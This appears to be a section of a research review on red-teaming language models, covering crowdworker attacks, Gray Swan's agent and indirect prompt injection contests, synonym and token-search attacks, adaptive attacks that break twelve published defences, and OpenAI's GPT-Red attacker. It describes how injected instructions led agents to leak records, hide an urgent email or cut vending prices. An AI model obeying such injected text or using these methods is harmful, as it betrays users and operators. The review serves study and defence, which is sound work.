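- **A task that requires skill to fail.** The classifier had only 304 million parameters and often failed because it did not understand the text. A larger model might fix that without showing how to stop a capable system from deliberately causing harm.

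The team decided to work first on simpler tasks that a program could check, since these would give results much faster.

### What the minutes leave out

Time per failure is useful when attackers may submit anything because, unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't require a limit on how much they change an input. It can also be converted into money. Redwood put the cost of 13 minutes of a contractor's work at about $8, compared with roughly $10,000 to find one failure of the baseline classifier by labelling random sentences. These costs are for different kinds of failure, however, because contractors wrote the continuations themselves, and the generator might almost never produce such sentences.

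The measure also depends on who is attacking. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. The contractor who needed 3.5 hours to find one failure without the tool took almost five times as long as the average for the final classifier, despite attacking an earlier version. A single success cannot measure a contractor's ability, but differences between attackers could well be larger than the effect of adversarial training. Random assignment makes the comparison between classifiers fairer but does not show how long a more skilled group would take.

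Attackers also learn as they work. According to Surge AI, its workers' first simple tricks failed, but once they found an approach that succeeded, they tried variations on it. If an attacker spends three hours finding a new weakness and then produces 19 more failures from it at ten minutes each, the average is 18.5 minutes per failure, although the first took 180. The average is more useful to someone buying training data, but someone who cannot tolerate any failure needs to know how long the first one takes. The average also does not show how many separate weaknesses remain, since Ziegler thought the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed.

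The results count a vague hint at an old injury the same as a vivid death. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the people who checked the test snippets could not answer "Unsure", and they marked many borderline cases as injuries. Contractors were also more likely to write borderline snippets when they faced a more robust classifier. The time needed to find a clear injury may therefore have more than doubled, but Redwood did not measure it separately.

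Finally, the figures come from contractors who had unusually good access to the classifier. They saw its exact score after every edit, and their tool used its gradients. Someone attacking a filter that only accepts or rejects text would probably need longer. Redwood gave the contractors these advantages, and let them write continuations the generator was unlikely to produce, because it wanted to find weaknesses that a future AI system might exploit if it tried to get past its own filter.

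## Public contests against deployed models and agents

The year before Redwood began its experiment, researchers at Facebook asked crowdworkers to attack chatbots. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) told each worker to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke offensive replies. The worker marked every reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages. About 40% were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those. If the bots wrote half of the messages, more than a quarter of their replies were offensive. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) reported "serious safety issues" in GPT-2, DialoGPT and BlenderBot, three standard systems of the time.

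For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. Most worked through Mechanical Turk for $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, and 17 worked through Upwork for $20 an hour. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave the attack two chances to succeed. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

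Workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were attacking. One kind was given a prompt containing examples of good behaviour. This prompt had seemed effective on a fixed set of test questions, but it made no clear difference against live attackers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer, worked better on larger models according to an automatic harmlessness score, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The strongest defence generated 16 replies and showed only the two that an automatic judge rated least harmful, but these replies tended to be evasive.

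People often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some repeatedly filled in the same template because they earned more by finishing more sets. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that did not appear in the collection.

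### The 2025 agent contest

In September 2024, the security company Gray Swan opened the Arena, a website where anyone can compete for money by attacking AI models. Its largest early contest, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, targeted agents, models that can act through tools such as a database or a shop's checkout. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored the contest along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

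*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked 22 models, identified only by false names, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In each scenario, they had to make the agent take a specific action that its instructions prohibited, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. They could type the attack into the chat or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or email. New scenarios appeared each week. An automatic judge evaluated each submission, and participants could appeal its decisions to human experts. Participants won prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model.

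In the contest that Gray Swan (2025) describes, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and broke every model in every target scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, though differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap.

After the contest, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single try succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and within ten tries most models had failed in nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini failed too, although neither had been in the contest. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to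 share weaknesses. One template, which needed only a new harmful request each time, worked in 58% of scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which every attack was indirect. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, an agent sorting email had to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

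Participants controlled a fixed part of one email, file, web page or similar source. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection. The bound is not strict, because an attacker with more skill or time could do better.

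In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply for concealment. The organisers excluded four pilot scenarios, leaving 37. Participants held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times.

Overall, 3.2% of chats succeeded. The rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as email or shopping systems (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded especially often when it was operating a computer (16.2%).

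Participants chose which model to attack. To keep reputations from influencing the choice, the organisers gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. The first model on the list was the default, so the default was effectively random.

The organisers removed exact duplicates by computing a hash of each attack, a short code derived from its text. If two attacks on the same model and scenario had the same hash, the organisers kept only one. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so reworded copies still count.

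These results describe the models more than the products built on them. The organisers disabled step-by-step reasoning for most models and asked companies to switch off the separate filters that many products use as extra protection.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Across the whole set, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus. These figures are biased toward robust models, because most of the attacks came from models that were easier to break. Each model's figure also includes attacks originally collected from that model. The 2.5% for Opus is about 67 attacks, probably including at least 22 that had already beaten it in the contest.

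### Later rounds and the people who pay for them

By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests with 147 models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the newest contest, held from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October with its largest contest so far, IPI Black, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that companies had made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled participants could usually break even the best ones within about a day. The best performer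 on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

Gray Swan sells security testing to some of the companies whose models it ranks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and runs private contests for them. The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists IPI Black under third-party evaluations, although Reflection helped pay for it. Anthropic proposed the indirect prompt injection contest and advised on its design, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate.

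None of this is evidence that anyone rigged a result. The British and American governments' AI institutes helped with the scenarios or the scoring, and the random names made it harder for participants to favour a company. But the names could not stop a sponsor from influencing which scenarios the contest included. Sponsors also receive the attacks on their own models and can train against them before the next round. Outsiders can check only part of the work, because Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks and shared the full data with just the two government institutes.

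### What a success rate depends on

Contests count attempts differently. In the indirect prompt injection contest, a chat that nobody submitted for judging counted as a failure. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of chats would have raised the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. For the 2025 contest, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average of 12.7%. This is probably because the paper's average is based on user sessions, each of which can include many attempts. Gray Swan's tracker defines an attempt as a single user message.

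The two contests offered almost the same prize money per participant, about $86. That comes to $2.77 per successful attack in the first and $4.63 in the second, but these figures don't measure the cost of producing a success, because most of the work was unpaid. If organisers pay for every success, participants gain by repeating an attack that works, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers gained by reusing templates. Offering a prize for the first success against each model instead rewards participants for trying models that are hard to break.

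About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity in the indirect prompt injection contest. They averaged roughly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a few dozen experts take part. Gray Swan's tracker lists 4,508 participants and 157,308 successes, but only 1,179 participants ever broke a model.

A model that joins a contest late faces attackers who already know which attacks work. OpenAI's o3 entered near the end of the 2025 contest, and the organisers warned that this might have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

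Participants saw each agent's reply and could revise an attack before submitting it. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may never learn how an agent responded, so would probably need more attempts.

A model's attack success rate depends partly on whether participants keep attacking it after they first succeed. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and an attacker first succeeds against each on the hundredth attempt. If the attacker then leaves the first model alone, its attack success rate is 1%. If the attacker sends the second model 100 reworded copies of the successful attack and half of them work, its rate is 51 out of 200, or 25.5%. Something similar may have happened in the indirect prompt injection contest, where successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that participants had found effective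 strategies and were reusing them.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their attack success rates. Most of the models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people, models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates, and the order stayed largely the same throughout the contest. CAISI, the American institute that helped analyse the data, recommends such comparisons in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* to help users judge the risk of different models.

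### Success per attempt and scenarios broken

A contest can also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. The two measures give very different impressions of the gap between the strongest and weakest models:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 19,600 | 12,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Approximate number of successes | 1,670 | 60 |
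| Scenarios broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Scenarios expected if every attempt had the same chance | 37 | 30 |

Attacks succeeded 17 times as often per attempt against Gemini as against Opus. The number of scenarios in which each model was broken differed by a factor of less than three, partly because Gemini was broken in all 37 and could not score any higher.

The last row comes from a simple calculation. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts on Opus evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. With a 0.5% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

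1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80%

and 80% of 37 is about 30. Participants actually broke 13, so their successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. Some scenarios may have been much harder than others, or participants may have spent most of their time on those they had already broken. Either way, the 0.5% rate is a poor guide to any one scenario. It is too low for some of the 13 and probably too high for many of the other 24.

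The success rate per attempt is more useful to a company that can detect attackers and ban them after a few tries, while someone facing a persistent attacker needs to know the share of scenarios that can be broken at all. That share cannot fall as people make more attempts, so comparing it between a small contest and a large one is misleading. Opus might have failed in more than 13 scenarios if it had received as many attempts as Gemini.

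### When a large haul is one attack repeated

Companies also train their models on successful attacks, but a collection of thousands may contain only a few distinct ideas. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a better defence. The attacks came from two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write indirect prompt injections.

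Both tools attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table shows the highest success rate among the three attacks on 40 test tasks.

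| Model and training | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying examples | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was small. The largest gap, in the first row, is 19 tasks against 11, and the others are one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those two rows are a poor test of the effect of quantity. The results are good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they only weakly suggest that it makes the defence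 worse.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it can earn its reward by reusing that technique across tasks. Both tools also reward variety, but that reward depends on wording, and RL-Hammer's designers found that their tool could obtain it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. Another model then graded how fully the techniques on the list explained a new attack, giving a score E from 0 to 1. Their own attack tool, part of a system called PIPETTE, earns an extra reward of

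r = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A reworded copy of an old attack has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing, and so does a new idea that fails.

The researchers also used the score to test how much each collection covered. On Qwen3-4B, the techniques in RL-Hammer's collection scored only about 0.20 at explaining a set of unfamiliar attacks, and the score stopped improving early in the search. PISmith's score stagnated or fell, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Agents trained with PIPETTE failed on at most 10% of the test tasks, even when attackers could revise each injection about 250 times. However, PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, so greater variety may not account for all of the improvement.

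Human contests have a milder version of this problem. Dziemian and colleagues searched their 2,679 selected attacks for groups with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups, which together contained 117 attacks, or about 4% of the selection. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But the organisers had already limited the selection to nine attacks per model and scenario, and a search for similar wording misses attacks that use the same idea in different words. The full set of 8,648 successes could therefore be much more repetitive.

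### What the instructions lead people to look for

The organisers' instructions also influence the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers a few sample topics and otherwise encouraged creativity, and none of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models could write Python.

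Feffer and colleagues then used an AI attacker to test the effect of instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of the Gray Swan contests, and rewrote each to ask for different harms at different levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, the attacker wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

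Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Naming a broad kind of harm led to more successes overall than naming a narrower one, but the pattern varied, and the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm.

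The type of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model. Switching the type of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching the model. Two contests could therefore rank the same models differently if one tested for privacy violations and the other for dangerous advice.

The evidence is strongest for the type of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers varied deliberately. The findings on examples and definitions come from comparing only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. The experiment had no human participants, who might ignore a badly written instruction or ask what it means. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions, or at least describe them, alongside any success rate. Readers can then check whether an exercise that found few examples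 of a harm had asked attackers to look for it.

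## People and algorithms attacking the same defences

Contests show how often people can break a model, but not whether a program would have found the same failures. Programs are clearly better at finding small image changes that fool a model, because nobody could work out thousands of coordinated pixel changes by hand. They did much worse with text for years.

### Why gradient search is weaker on words

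A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. The model turns each token into an embedding, and the gradient shows which way to move that embedding to raise the loss, but the new point almost never matches a real token. The attacker has to switch to a different token, whose embedding is often so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the change in loss well. Trying every combination is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens.

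In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how often text attacks miss a solution that exists. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small language model, continue a text in a very unlikely way. They then ran two published attacks on the same problems. The better attack solved 11.1% and the other 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, these rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

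Carlini and colleagues had much more success with images. They used projected gradient descent to make small changes to an image, and every open model they tested that accepts pictures produced toxic text, with a 100% success rate. They concluded that the failure of existing text attacks was not evidence that a model was robust, and conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

### Swapping words for synonyms

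Any change to text is visible, so text has no equivalent of a faint pixel change, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Attackers instead tried to preserve the text's meaning. TextFooler, a program from 2019, replaced words with near-synonyms until a classifier changed its answer. It fooled a film-review classifier on more than 80% of reviews. An earlier program made the same kind of substitutions using a genetic algorithm.

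Many of these successes were invalid. In one favourable review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether changes made by TextFooler and a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. When people saw real sentences mixed with TextFooler's, they told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

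The researchers then made TextFooler accept only much closer synonyms and reject grammatical errors. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, but the attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% of texts to 5–15%.

Loose rules had also made TextFooler look like a better search method than it was. It had more reported successes than the genetic algorithm, but when Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same rules, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

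*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) later reached a similar conclusion about validity. Crowdworkers judged whether replacement words kept the meaning of the originals. For every attack tested, they tended to disagree that the meaning was kept, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

### People try the same task

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 43 crowdworkers the same task as the algorithms. Each worker tried to make a classifier misjudge four film reviews by replacing individual words, without changing the sentiment or making the text ungrammatical. Workers saw the classifier's confidence after every change, and the page highlighted the most influential words. Other people then judged the sentiment of the edited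 reviews.

| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Share of those that kept their sentiment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. By this measure, people did worse than all four programs. Keeping the sentiment is easier than keeping the meaning, so TextFooler's 93% is compatible with the poor ratings that Morris and colleagues found.

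People needed an average of 10.9 queries to fool the classifier, while some of the programs needed thousands. But people were slow. Mozes and colleagues paid crowdworkers $12.40 for an assignment of four reviews that they expected to take less than an hour, but it took 111 minutes on average. Researchers who specialised in language processing succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers.

A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people replaced emotionally loaded words more often than the programs did. This may be why so many of their edits changed the sentiment.

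The task suited programs unusually well. The text was fixed, the only permitted move was to replace a word, and each replacement received an exact score. People had little opportunity to invent new approaches.

### A quarter of a million queries for 20 tokens

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, dropped the requirement that the altered text read naturally. They left a harmful request unchanged and had a program search for a string of tokens to add to it that would make the model answer instead of refusing. The program used gradients only to suggest replacement tokens, then tested the suggestions on the model.

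This became the best-known token search, and it confirmed the conjecture Carlini and colleagues had made a month earlier. In 88% of cases, it made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, produce an exact harmful text chosen in advance, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. On a small Llama 2 model, the figures were 57% and 3%.

The search used 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues' hardest attack on CIFAR-10 images took only 20 steps from each starting point.

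Zou and colleagues also computed strings on open models and used them against the commercial models of 2023. When they tried several strings per request, at least one worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2.

One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, after which nearly all of them worked. A little human effort could therefore find failures that a very long search had missed. However, the researcher was adding to the program's attack, so this does not show how well people would have done alone.

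### Twelve defences attacked again

Developers often test a defence on a static set of attacks that other people wrote before the defence existed. Adaptive attacks are a harder test and have broken many defences for image classifiers.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker:

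- **Gradient.** This was the token search that Zou and colleagues had introduced.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then made it more likely to write attacks that scored well.
- **Search.** A language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

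The table gives the highest success rate reported for an automated attack on each defence. For defences added to another model, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
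| RPO | Adds a computed protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Search | 71% |
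| Data Sentinel | Runs a hidden test on the input | Reinforcement learning | All cases |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

MELON partly relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. The search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

A static test can be badly misleading even without an added defence. The next table compares a standard attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, with the search attack on the same 80 cases. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

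| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

On the static test, GPT-5 Mini looked immune. An attacker who could revise the text broke it in three-quarters of the cases.

### How people compared with the search

The participants succeeded in every scenario they were given. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Their success rates per attempt are a poor measure of the defences, because the contest rewarded short attacks and so people kept revising ones that already worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 43.7% of attempts succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, but this is weak evidence that Spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

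Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack directly on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But up to 500 people took part, while the search was run only once and its results varied a lot between runs. Several runs would probably have succeeded in more scenarios.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, which did better than the other two people. There is therefore strong evidence that a crowd found attacks the search missed, but only weak evidence that a skilled person was better than the search.

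### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Such a defence might still be useful to someone who mainly faces casual attackers. But the search attack needed fairly few queries, with a median of at most 110 for any combination of model and defence. The reinforcement learning attack needed more, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.

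The researchers mostly tested each defence as its original paper had, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. For example, an attack on StruQ had to make the model print a particular phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers had to produce harmful content.

For each defence, the team picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. This fairly tests whether a defence can fail, but it does not show which attacker is best. They used the gradient attack only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, and they still considered such attacks unreliable on text.

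The study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails, because it left out systems that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted material. The researchers excluded these systems because the injected text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. Such systems do, however, suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

Some of the twelve defences helped a model that was already fairly robust. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%, while Spotlighting did not reduce it. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini much more often.

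### GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much stronger automated attacker. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it to write prompt injections, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage for one of its recent commercial models. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data.
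2. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, observes the results and revises them.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. It earns nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by altering material that an outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
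6. Training updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could resist every attack by ignoring everything it reads. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller experiments, defenders that trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of techniques, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks written for one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

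GPT-Red also has advantages that many outsiders lack. It often has access to everything the defender did in response to a draft, along with the defender's probabilities for each token.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test drafts first.

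The human figure is hard to interpret because contest participants varied greatly in skill and divided their effort unevenly among 13 models. It is also unclear how OpenAI combined their results, because the paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate, while the announcement describes it as a share of scenarios. In the same contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 35% of scenarios, so GPT-5.1's 13% would be surprisingly low if it counted every scenario that anybody broke. If it is an average over individual attacks, it understates what the whole group could do.

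This may explain much of the contrast with the 2025 study, where people succeeded in 100% of scenarios because a single success by anyone counted. GPT-Red is also a far more capable attacker than the search program in that study. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people.

GPT-Red also broke an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

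### How far later models improved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions since GPT-5.2.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote in the 2025 contest | Resisted all of them |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
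| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first and third rows again show how static tests differ from harder ones. Someone who used only the old human attacks would conclude that GPT-5.6 had no weakness to prompt injection. Some of the failures in the third row may be scoring errors, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as far from solved.

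OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user, and that the model's ordinary abilities did not decline. The improvements over earlier models are large, but they don't show how much GPT-Red contributed, because GPT-5.6 differs from those models in other ways and OpenAI has not published a version of it trained without GPT-Red.

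The test also favoured GPT-5.6 because GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6 as it went, but nobody had retrained it to beat that model. KataGo's defences similarly held up against the attackers they were built to stop but failed against new ones that researchers trained. A harder test of GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against the finished model.

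### Do people still find what programs miss?

In October 2025, people still outperformed attack programs, at least when they worked in a large group. The GPT-Red results from July 2026 suggest that the best program now finds more successful attacks than typical contest participants given the same scenario and goal. This may not hold for every kind of attack, since GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and requests for dangerous information.

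The program may have missed some failures that people found, even though its total was higher. GPT-Red failed in 16% of the contest scenarios, and the published totals do not show whether anyone succeeded in those. Testing this would require comparing the failures that people and the program each found in the same model with similar effort.

People also still break newer models, including the most robust one in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Automated testing and training had therefore not removed every weakness people could find, though a program attacking the same model might also have found those that remained.

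People's clearest remaining role is deciding what to test. GPT-Red works within a scenario that somebody else sets up, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

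## Threat models and costs compared

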